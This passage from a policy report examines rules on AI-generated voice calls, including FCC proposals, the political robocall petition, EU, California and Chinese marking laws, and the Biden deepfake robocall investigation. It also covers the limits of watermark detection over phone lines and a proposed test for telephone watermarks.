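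The FCC asked whether the disclosure should include a special tone, an icon or a badge on the screen. An audible tone has a good chance of surviving any codec that leaves the speech intelligible, but an icon would need data sent alongside the audio, which an old link on the route can drop. The agency also asked whether callers could keep relying on consent they had already collected, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting ordinary recorded ones.

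A clinic could comply without a detector, but enforcement would depend on the voice's origin in cases where it doesn't today. Suppose two companies have consent and play a recorded message with no announcement. One hired an actor, and the other used a speech generator. Both are in the same position under the current ruling, but under the proposal only the second would have broken the law, and an investigator would have to show which company used the generator. The FCC raised a related question when it asked whether people would benefit from a disclosure that applied to AI-generated calls but not to other artificial or prerecorded ones.

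People who use a synthetic voice because of a speech disability would have been exempt from the consent and identification requirements, as long as their calls contained no advertising. The FCC did not intend to ask them for proof of a disability because it thought doing so could be burdensome and invade their privacy. A detector alone could not apply this exemption, because a speech aid and a fraudster's generator may produce the same kind of sound.

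The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's account of recent FCC action includes the 2024 ruling but no disclosure rule, and it lists a bill in Congress that would create one. A later FCC draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), deals mainly with how people withdraw consent, and its summary of changes includes nothing on AI disclosure. The draft is weaker evidence because it belongs to a different proceeding, but it suggests that the agency's attention has shifted to making the consent rules easier for callers to follow.

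### The petition to free political calls from consent

On 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes a request to make "noncommercial, political calls" to mobiles without prior consent, using an artificial or recorded voice, including an AI-generated one.

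*Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) describes proposed limits under which a caller could make three calls in any 30 days and would have to stop within 10 days of a request. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the petition, calls the three-call limit meaningless because so many campaigns, committees and non-profits could each use it. If 20 groups targeted the same voter, they could make 60 calls in a month. Because of the 10-day delay, a voter who objected in the last week of a campaign might get no relief until after the election.

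The Club for Growth says the change would help political groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). It also argues that the current rules restrict free speech and that unsolicited automated calls to landlines are already legal. The landline comparison is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally support tighter rules for landlines.

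Opponents expect more deception if the FCC grants the petition. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Swenson also reports concerns that AI systems conversing with voters could make false promises about a candidate or collect what voters tell them. Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

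The petition asks the agency to waive the consent requirement, which is separate from the rule that a message must open by naming whoever is responsible. If the waiver covered only consent, a campaign using an artificial voice would still have to identify itself, but it would not have to say that the voice is artificial. Detecting the voice would matter less than it does now, because a call's legality would depend on its political purpose, the number of calls and how the caller handled requests to stop. An investigator could check most of that from the message and the call records.

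The FCC seems not to have granted the request before the election on 3 November. Asking for comments was a routine step and no order was planned, a spokesperson for the agency said to Al Jazeera, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The privacy group EPIC reported its own objections on 30 October and mentioned no decision. The petition may still be pending, since having no plans to grant it is not the same as refusing it.

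### State laws and bills in Congress

Some states go further than the FCC by requiring disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 2905, in force since January 2025, covers machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages. State law already required a live human voice to introduce such a message and ask whether the person wants to hear it. Under the amendment, the introduction must also say if the message uses an artificial voice, meaning one that AI generated or significantly altered. Because this disclosure is spoken, it doesn't depend on a special signal surviving the phone line.

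Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws in 2026 that require disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign communications, according to EconoTimes. How far each law applies to phone calls depends on what it counts as a communication. The Club for Growth petition concerns consent under federal law, so granting it would not by itself cancel a state's disclosure requirement.

The QUIET Act, a bill in Congress, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI "to emulate a human being". It would also double the maximum penalty for certain violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. The doubled penalty would depend heavily on evidence about the voice, because prosecutors would have to show that the caller used AI rather than a human mimic. A separate bill, H.R. 334, would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller and the calling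 system to release the line within five seconds of learning that the recipient has hung up. Testing compliance with the line-release rule would involve checking the equipment, not analysing the voice.

Neither bill had become law when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in May 2026, and Congress had held no hearings on robocalls since January 2025. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

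### Europe's duties to tell people

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides its transparency duties between the company that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. For a conversational phone agent, the simplest solution is a spoken announcement at the start of the call, because the Act requires that people be informed by the time of the first interaction.

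This duty falls on the developer of the clinic's phone agent, not on the clinic as such. The developer could comply by building in an opening announcement. If the clinic then found a way to turn it off, responsibility would be less clear, especially if the clinic had altered the system enough to become a provider itself.

Article 50(4) requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses AI to produce a deepfake, to "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places, events or other things and would falsely appear authentic. That definition probably covers a cloned voice of the patient's own doctor but not a stock voice that resembles nobody in particular.

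Some calls may fall under neither duty. If the clinic plays a one-way reminder in a stock voice and hangs up, the system arguably doesn't interact with the patient, so Article 50(1) may not apply. The voice imitates nobody, so Article 50(4) may not apply either. The generator's developer would still have to mark the audio under Article 50(2), but the patient can't hear that mark.

Neither duty requires a detector to comply. An authority investigating a call that had no announcement would need some evidence that the voice was artificial, but that evidence could come from the clinic's contract with its supplier as easily as from the audio.

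### Marks that the generator must add

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act explicitly depends on detection. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". California's AI Transparency Act and China's labelling measures also require hidden marks. The table compares them.

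| Law | Mark required in synthetic audio | How durable it must be | Does the law set a phone or codec test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | A machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable as artificial | Robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | A hidden disclosure with the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible | No |
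| China's labelling measures | An audible label and a hidden label in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | No set level, but nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label | No |

The EU's phrase "technically feasible" can be argued either way for phone calls. A provider could say that no published test shows any of the leading watermarks surviving AMR or EVS, so the law can't require it. A regulator could reply that Looney and Gaubitch recovered a watermark after Opus at 8 kbit/s, and that a provider selling voices for phone calls should at least have tried. Under the Act, providers must also consider cost, the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which technical standards may describe. A standard that included a telephone test would help settle the argument.

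The preamble to the Act lets providers choose among techniques including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logs and fingerprints (stored descriptions of the content that a company can compare with a recording). This choice matters for calls because a log can still help identify speech after the phone line has removed every mark from the audio.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help providers comply. The European Commission's first draft, from December 2025, combined several layers of marking because no single technique was good enough. The Commission planned to finish the code by mid-2026. Layers protect a published file well because a watermark may remain after someone strips the metadata. A phone call always strips the metadata, so the provider must rely on the watermark and any records it keeps.

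Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. The deadline for older voice generators therefore depends on the final text of that amendment.

California's law covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, delayed its start from January to August 2026. Providers must offer a free detection tool that accepts uploaded content or a web link, so a patient who wanted to check a call would have to record it first and upload audio that the phone line had already damaged.

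The required identifier is also hard to fit in a watermark. AudioSeal's message has 16 bits, but a company that generates 100 million clips a day would need at least 27 bits to number one day's output, before recording the time or the system's version. The law allows the mark to link to a web page with these details, which saves space, but the detector must still read the link correctly. The law requires the details only as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, so a provider might defend using a simpler mark for phone audio, though the law has no explicit exception for it.

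China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The audible label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, at the start, at the end or partway through the audio. The accompanying national standard uses a short-long, short-short pattern, which is Morse code for "AI". An audible rhythm should survive a phone line far better than the hidden label, which the measures require only in the file's metadata.

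A Chinese provider can supply audio without the audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record could help trace a call even if no mark survived transmission. The rest of the measures focus on files and online services, and they don't explain how a label should pass from a generator into an ordinary phone call.

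### Carriers check the number, not the voice

US telephone companies have many duties to stop illegal calls, but none of those listed by the Congressional Research Service requires them to detect an AI voice or preserve a watermark. The table shows the main duties.

| Duty | What the company has to do | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Know your customer | Verify who is buying the service before letting them make calls | The customer |
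| Caller authentication (STIR/SHAKEN) | Sign the calling number, or check the signature | The call's set-up message |
| Do-not-originate lists | Block calls from numbers that should never make any | The number |
| Traceback | Answer within 24 hours when investigators ask where a call came from | Call records |

All four work equally well with a human or a synthetic voice. Traceback, for example, starts with the company that delivered the suspicious call. Each company names the one that passed it the call, until investigators reach the company that first accepted it. They can then identify the customer and ask how the customer made the voice. The codec at each step doesn't matter because investigators follow records rather than sound.

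Some carriers also voluntarily use software to look for suspicious calling patterns, such as thousands of short calls from one number. This too can work without listening to the conversation.

When the FCC proposed the disclosure rule in 2024, it asked how it could encourage technology that detects AI-generated voices on phones or in networks, warns the person called and perhaps blocks similar calls later. Its examples included Google's scam warnings, a Microsoft service for telephone companies and OriginStory, a system that would watermark human speech as it is recorded. The proposal did not require anyone to use these products.

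Two of the examples might not detect a synthetic voice. Google's system looks for language and conversation patterns typical of scams, and the FCC describes Microsoft's as detecting potential phone scams by analysing calls in real time. OriginStory does deal with the voice, but its mark would have to survive the same codecs as any other watermark, and a human caller without the system would have no mark.

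Privacy is the main argument against requiring carriers to analyse call audio. A detector in the network would have to process innocent people's calls to find the few with AI-generated speech, and the FCC reminded companies that laws on intercepting communications still apply. The agency asked whether the recipient, the caller or both should have to consent. Requiring the caller's consent would let a fraudster avoid detection by refusing. A detector on the recipient's phone avoids sending the audio elsewhere, but it still analyses the speech of a caller who may not know about it.

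The FCC also asked whether such systems might block legitimate AI calls, including public safety messages and calls from people with disabilities. A lawful call can use a synthetic voice, so a carrier that relied on the detector's score alone would block some lawful calls. The carrier would also need to know whether the recipient had consented or an exemption applied, which it can't determine from the sound of the call.

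California comes closest to requiring companies that pass on content to look for marks. From January 2027, large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms, and search engines, must check whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted format, let users see that data, and not knowingly remove it. The law expressly excludes telecommunications services, so telephone companies can keep using codecs that destroy marks.

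China similarly requires online platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell users when content is AI-generated. If a file has no label but the platform finds other traces of synthesis, it must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content. Of these laws, this rule comes closest to requiring a synthetic-speech detector, but it applies to content that platforms distribute online, not to phone calls.

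Phone makers have a narrower duty in California. Devices first produced for sale there from 2028 must let users add a hidden mark to the photos, video and audio they record. The mark could help show that a voice memo came from a real microphone. The law doesn't require phones to mark the speech they send during a call or to check the speech they receive.

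## Can such rules be enforced when detection fails on the line?

Investigators can enforce rules on artificial voices without a working detector if the call left records and someone follows them. The best-documented example is the set of calls imitating President Biden that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. Company records led to the man who ordered the calls, while public detection tools gave conflicting results on the recording. Even so, a jury acquitted him, and he has refused to pay his fine.

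### Following the calls back

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes the scheme. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script telling Democrats to "save" their vote for November. A street magician used ElevenLabs' software to generate a recording of it in Biden's voice. Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded messages, then placed 9,581 calls using equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a related firm. The often-repeated figure of 25,000 calls is the upper end of an early estimate.

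The calls displayed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair. Confused voters started calling that number within minutes, and the person who used it complained to the state attorney general the next morning.

The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls for US authorities, found that many of the New Hampshire calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom, which named Life as its customer. The New Hampshire Attorney General's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) reports that the state had identified Life as the source by 6 February, 16 days after the calls. In its answers to an FCC subpoena, dated the next day, Life named Voice Broadcasting and that company's client, Kramer.

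Traceback doesn't rely on the number a call displays, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because they displayed a false one.

Most of the remaining evidence came from emails in which Kramer had sent Voice Broadcasting the voter list, the audio file, the starting time and the number to display. A payment record showed a $150 payment from his father to the magician. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. The records had led to him by then, but his interview with investigators helped establish intent because he said he had chosen the displayed number deliberately.

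### What the audio analysis contributed

Audio analysis produced the first lead. On 25 January, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) named ElevenLabs as the likely source. Pindrop had removed noise and silence from a recording, cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators.

ElevenLabs then traced the audio to a customer and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source quoted in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The customer's details could have led investigators to the magician sooner, but it is unclear whether ElevenLabs shared them. On 6 February the attorney general's office still couldn't confirm that the voice came from ElevenLabs.

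The public tools were less helpful. Murphy and colleagues ran the attorney general's copy through ElevenLabs' classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that the speech was synthetic or from ElevenLabs. It gave 84% for Pindrop's cleaned copy of the same call. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said the classifier could recognise the company's speech only from the raw file, which nobody who received the call would have.

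Two months later, Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, tested the attorney general's copy with four free tools. One gave a 69.7% likelihood of AI, ElevenLabs' tool again gave 2%, a third rated it "likely human", and the last returned an error message. One recording can't establish a tool's error rate, but this was a known fake from a mainstream generator, and a voter who checked it could easily have concluded it was real.

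The FCC barely needed audio detection to impose its fine. Its order cites Pindrop in a footnote, beside a news report of the magician's account. Staff checked that 3,000 of the calls had displayed the false number, and the agency charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total to $6 million. The law it used, the Truth in Caller ID Act, forbids misleading caller information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm, so calls using a human mimic could have broken it too. The cloned voice mattered mainly as evidence of intent and as a reason for a larger fine.

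### How the penalties and the prosecution ended

| Case | Outcome | Did it turn on detecting an AI voice? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024; he refuses to pay | No, on the false number and his intent |
| FCC against Lingo | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | No, on how Lingo had signed the calls |
| New Hampshire's prosecution of Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 counts, June 2025 | No, he admitted arranging the calls |
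| Lawsuit by voters and the League of Women Voters | $7,500 for each of three voters and a nationwide injunction, November 2025; he refuses to pay | No, Kramer never appeared to contest the facts |

Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His defence raised legal points that even a perfect detector would not have settled. He argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval, as Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His lawyers added that the message didn't include Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate.

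The civil case didn't test the audio evidence either. Kramer failed to appear, which courts treat as conceding the facts, so the court accepted the allegations. The consumer protection law the voters relied on also covers recorded messages of any origin, so that claim didn't require proof of AI. Kramer called the lawsuit a publicity stunt and said he would not pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

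The FCC can't enforce its fine on its own. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that someone who refuses to pay such a fine isn't bound by it until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The jury considers the case from scratch, and no interest accrues in the meantime. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029. There seem to be no reports that it has sued him.

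The agency had more leverage over Lingo than over the consultant, who could ignore a letter. It told other telephone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't deal with illegal calls within 48 hours, and a carrier can't survive that for long. In its settlement, Lingo also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly and follow strict procedures for signing numbers.

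New Hampshire was a favourable case for tracing because thousands of people received the same recording, the displayed number belonged to someone who complained at once, and US companies held the records. A fraudster who makes one live call from abroad to a single victim leaves investigators much less evidence.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Suppose a phone checks 1,000 calls for watermarks, and 100 of them use synthetic voices. The generators marked 60 of those 100, and half the marks survive the line, so the detector finds 30. That leaves 970 calls with no detected mark, of which 70 are synthetic. A call with no detected mark still has about a 7% chance of being synthetic, compared with 10% before the check.

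This calculation ignores false alarms. A 1% false alarm rate would take nine human calls out of the unmarked group and hardly change the answer.

In general, if a share p of calls is synthetic, generators mark a share m of those, and a share s of the marks survives, the chance that an unmarked call is synthetic is

p(1 − ms) / (1 − pms)

Better watermarks would lower this chance but not eliminate it. Even if every mark survived the line, it would still be 4.3%, because 40 of the synthetic voices never had a mark. If every generator added a mark but only half of the marks survived, it would be 5.3%.

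The check is even less informative about fraud, since fraudsters have a reason to choose generators that don't add marks. Suppose 20 of the 100 synthetic calls are fraudulent, only four of those 20 have a mark, and two of the four marks survive. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that a call is synthetic fraud from 2% to 1.9%. Displaying "no AI detected" on that basis would mislead the phone's owner.

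### What a found mark proves

Finding a mark is better evidence, but how much better depends on the false alarm rate. If the detector also finds marks in 1% of the 900 human calls, it flags nine of them along with the 30 marked synthetic calls, so 77% of the flagged calls are synthetic. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 97% are synthetic. That share would be far lower where synthetic calls are much rarer, as at the bank in earlier examples.

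Forgery is a separate problem that a stricter threshold may not solve. Suppose the 1,000 calls are instead recordings sent to a newspaper, and forgers have added convincing marks to five of the genuine ones. Even at a 0.1% false alarm rate, only 84% of the recordings flagged as marked would be synthetic. Forgers would also tend to target the most important recordings, because those are the ones people most want to discredit.

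Once an investigator has allowed for both errors, a mark is evidence that somebody put this speech through a particular company's software. It doesn't identify the caller or show that the call was unlawful. It is probably most useful for working out which company's logs and payment records to ask for.

### How much proof each response needs

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that Kramer's acquittal didn't prevent the civil claims, because a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while those claims only had to be shown to be more likely true than not.

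A phone warning needs less evidence than either. If a missed fraud does 50 times as much harm as a needless warning, a warning is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Blocking needs more evidence than a warning because a wrongly blocked call may be from a hospital. If that mistake does as much harm as a missed fraud, a company should block only when fraud is more likely than not. These ratios are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve every purpose.

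| Response | What a mistake costs | What a found mark should be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the phone | Needless worry, and distrust of a lawful caller | A message that the voice may be artificial, but not that the call is a scam |
| Blocking the call | A missed call that may be urgent | Nothing alone; the company also needs signs of illegality, such as a false number or a run of complaints |
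| Fine or civil damages | Money and reputation | Support for the claim that the voice was AI, alongside records linking the accused to the call |
| Criminal conviction | Possibly prison | Corroboration only; the prosecution must still prove who did it, with what intent, and that the law applies |

In the last two cases, the accused should get the recording, the detector's settings and its error rates on similar phone lines, not just a score. ElevenLabs' classifier gave both 2% and 84% for the same call, so neither number can be read as the probability that the voice was synthetic. A court would want to know how often the tool gives a score of 84% to a cleaned-up recording of a human caller, but nobody appears to have published that rate.

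### What to do about weak detection

Resemble AI has argued that watermarking should be the default because an optional mark protects too few people. The European Commission (2026) takes a similar position in its final code of practice, published in June. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, companies that sign the code agree to let the public check content for their marks. The New Hampshire call is a good argument for marking by default. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, and he used one of the best-known generators. Default marks would catch people like him if the marks survived the phone call.

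The strongest objections to requiring a mark are that criminals can learn which generators to avoid if the mark is well publicised, and that the phone line may remove it anyway. These problems reduce the benefit but don't eliminate it. Marking costs little, so catching a few careless offenders each year could justify it, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as evidence that a caller is human.

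That reliance worries people who hold the second position. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who tested 14 detection tools, told Tuquero, "I cannot recommend one for use". He was talking about detectors in general, but the objection applies at least as strongly to watermarks, because a missing mark is such weak evidence that a voice is real. People may trust an unmarked voice more than they would have trusted any voice before the check existed.

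Defenders of marking can answer that this is a problem of wording. A tool can report "no mark found" and add that most fakes may have none, instead of reporting "likely human", which the test can't support. That would help, though some users will take any negative result to mean the voice is human. A phone could avoid the problem by showing a message only when it finds a mark.

Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC during the Kramer case, argued in her statement on the fine that callers should have to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call. The Lingo settlement similarly places a duty on carriers, which have to know their customers. The League of Women Voters sued the companies as well as Kramer, and in a consent judgment (League of Women Voters, 2025), Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the robocall could have intimidated voters.

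These duties have the large advantage of not depending on the codec. One objection is that honest callers will comply while dishonest ones will lie, use a foreign carrier or, like Kramer, refuse to pay. This objection is weaker for bulk calls, because the caller needs a carrier and regulators can put pressure on the carrier. It is strong for a single fraudulent call, where a warning on the recipient's phone may be the only protection available in time.

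Certification would address the quality of the watermarks. Wen and colleagues complain that developers often test their own watermarks in isolation, against a limited set of attacks. They don't propose a certificate, but their complaint is the best argument for one, because a bank or regulator can't compare two products that were tested differently.

A certificate could also mislead buyers. Developers would train their watermarks for the listed codecs, and the EnCodec results described earlier show how narrow such watermarks can be. A pass would be weak evidence that a watermark resists deliberate removal, and the certificate would go out of date as networks adopt new codecs. An expiry date and tests on some undisclosed codecs would reduce these problems. The label should also state the test result, such as "found in 95% of ten-second calls over AMR-WB", because "robust" alone could lead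 buyers to assume too much.

### What a telephone test should specify

A useful test would set its conditions before anyone sees the results. The values below are one reasonable choice, based on failures seen in earlier experiments.

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Codecs | AMR at 4.75 and 12.2 kbit/s, AMR-WB at 12.65, EVS at 13.2, G.711 at 64, Opus at 16 and 24, and at least one neural codec |
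| Chains | A mobile codec, then G.711, then another mobile codec, plus a sample of real calls through carriers |
| Lost packets | 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, both scattered and in bursts, with the decoder's own concealment switched on |
| Replay | Several loudspeakers and phones, 10 to 50 centimetres apart, followed by a codec |
| Device processing | Noise suppression and automatic volume control, on and off |
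| Speech length | 2, 5 and 15 seconds of speech, not counting silence |
| Threshold | One setting for every line, chosen before the test |
| False alarms | No more than 0.1% in any condition |

The false alarm requirement accounts for much of the cost of testing. If a detector flags none of 3,000 independent unmarked clips, we can be 95% confident that its actual false alarm rate is below 0.1%. A test with 200 clips is far too small to show that. The unmarked clips need to go through the same lines as the marked ones, because some codecs make human speech look watermarked. They should also include people on speakerphones, voicemails played aloud and speech with other companies' marks.

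The testers should report detection rates separately from message-recovery rates, since a detector can often find a watermark without identifying whose it is. They should also publish the result for the worst condition alongside the average. A watermark detected on 99% of G.711 calls and 20% of AMR calls averages about 60%, which is far from the rate on either type of call.

An independent laboratory would have to keep the test clips private, as the organisers of the SAFE challenge did. The same set-up could test synthetic-speech detectors, using speech from new generators instead of marked speech.

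Existing watermark standards serve other purposes. In 2023, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a specification written by the industry group DASH-IF that helps video services trace pirated streams (DASH-IF, 2023). ATSC's *Audio Watermark Emission* (2026) defines the format of a watermark that television broadcasters can add to their audio. Both show that an industry can agree on a common watermark when the same companies control most of the distribution chain, which is not true of a telephone call.

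A telephone test would fit well in the European Commission's code, which has separate measures on the effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability of marks. The test could specify what the robustness measure means for calls. The Commission also paid for a study of audio marking to inform the code. Juvela, whose experiments with neural codecs appear above, co-wrote the study, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *MTG leads European Commission report on technical solutions* (2026).

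It is not clear whether ETSI, the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, the US standards agency NIST or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a suitable test in force or in draft. If one exists, watermark developers don't seem to have adopted it, since the studies described earlier each used their own test conditions.
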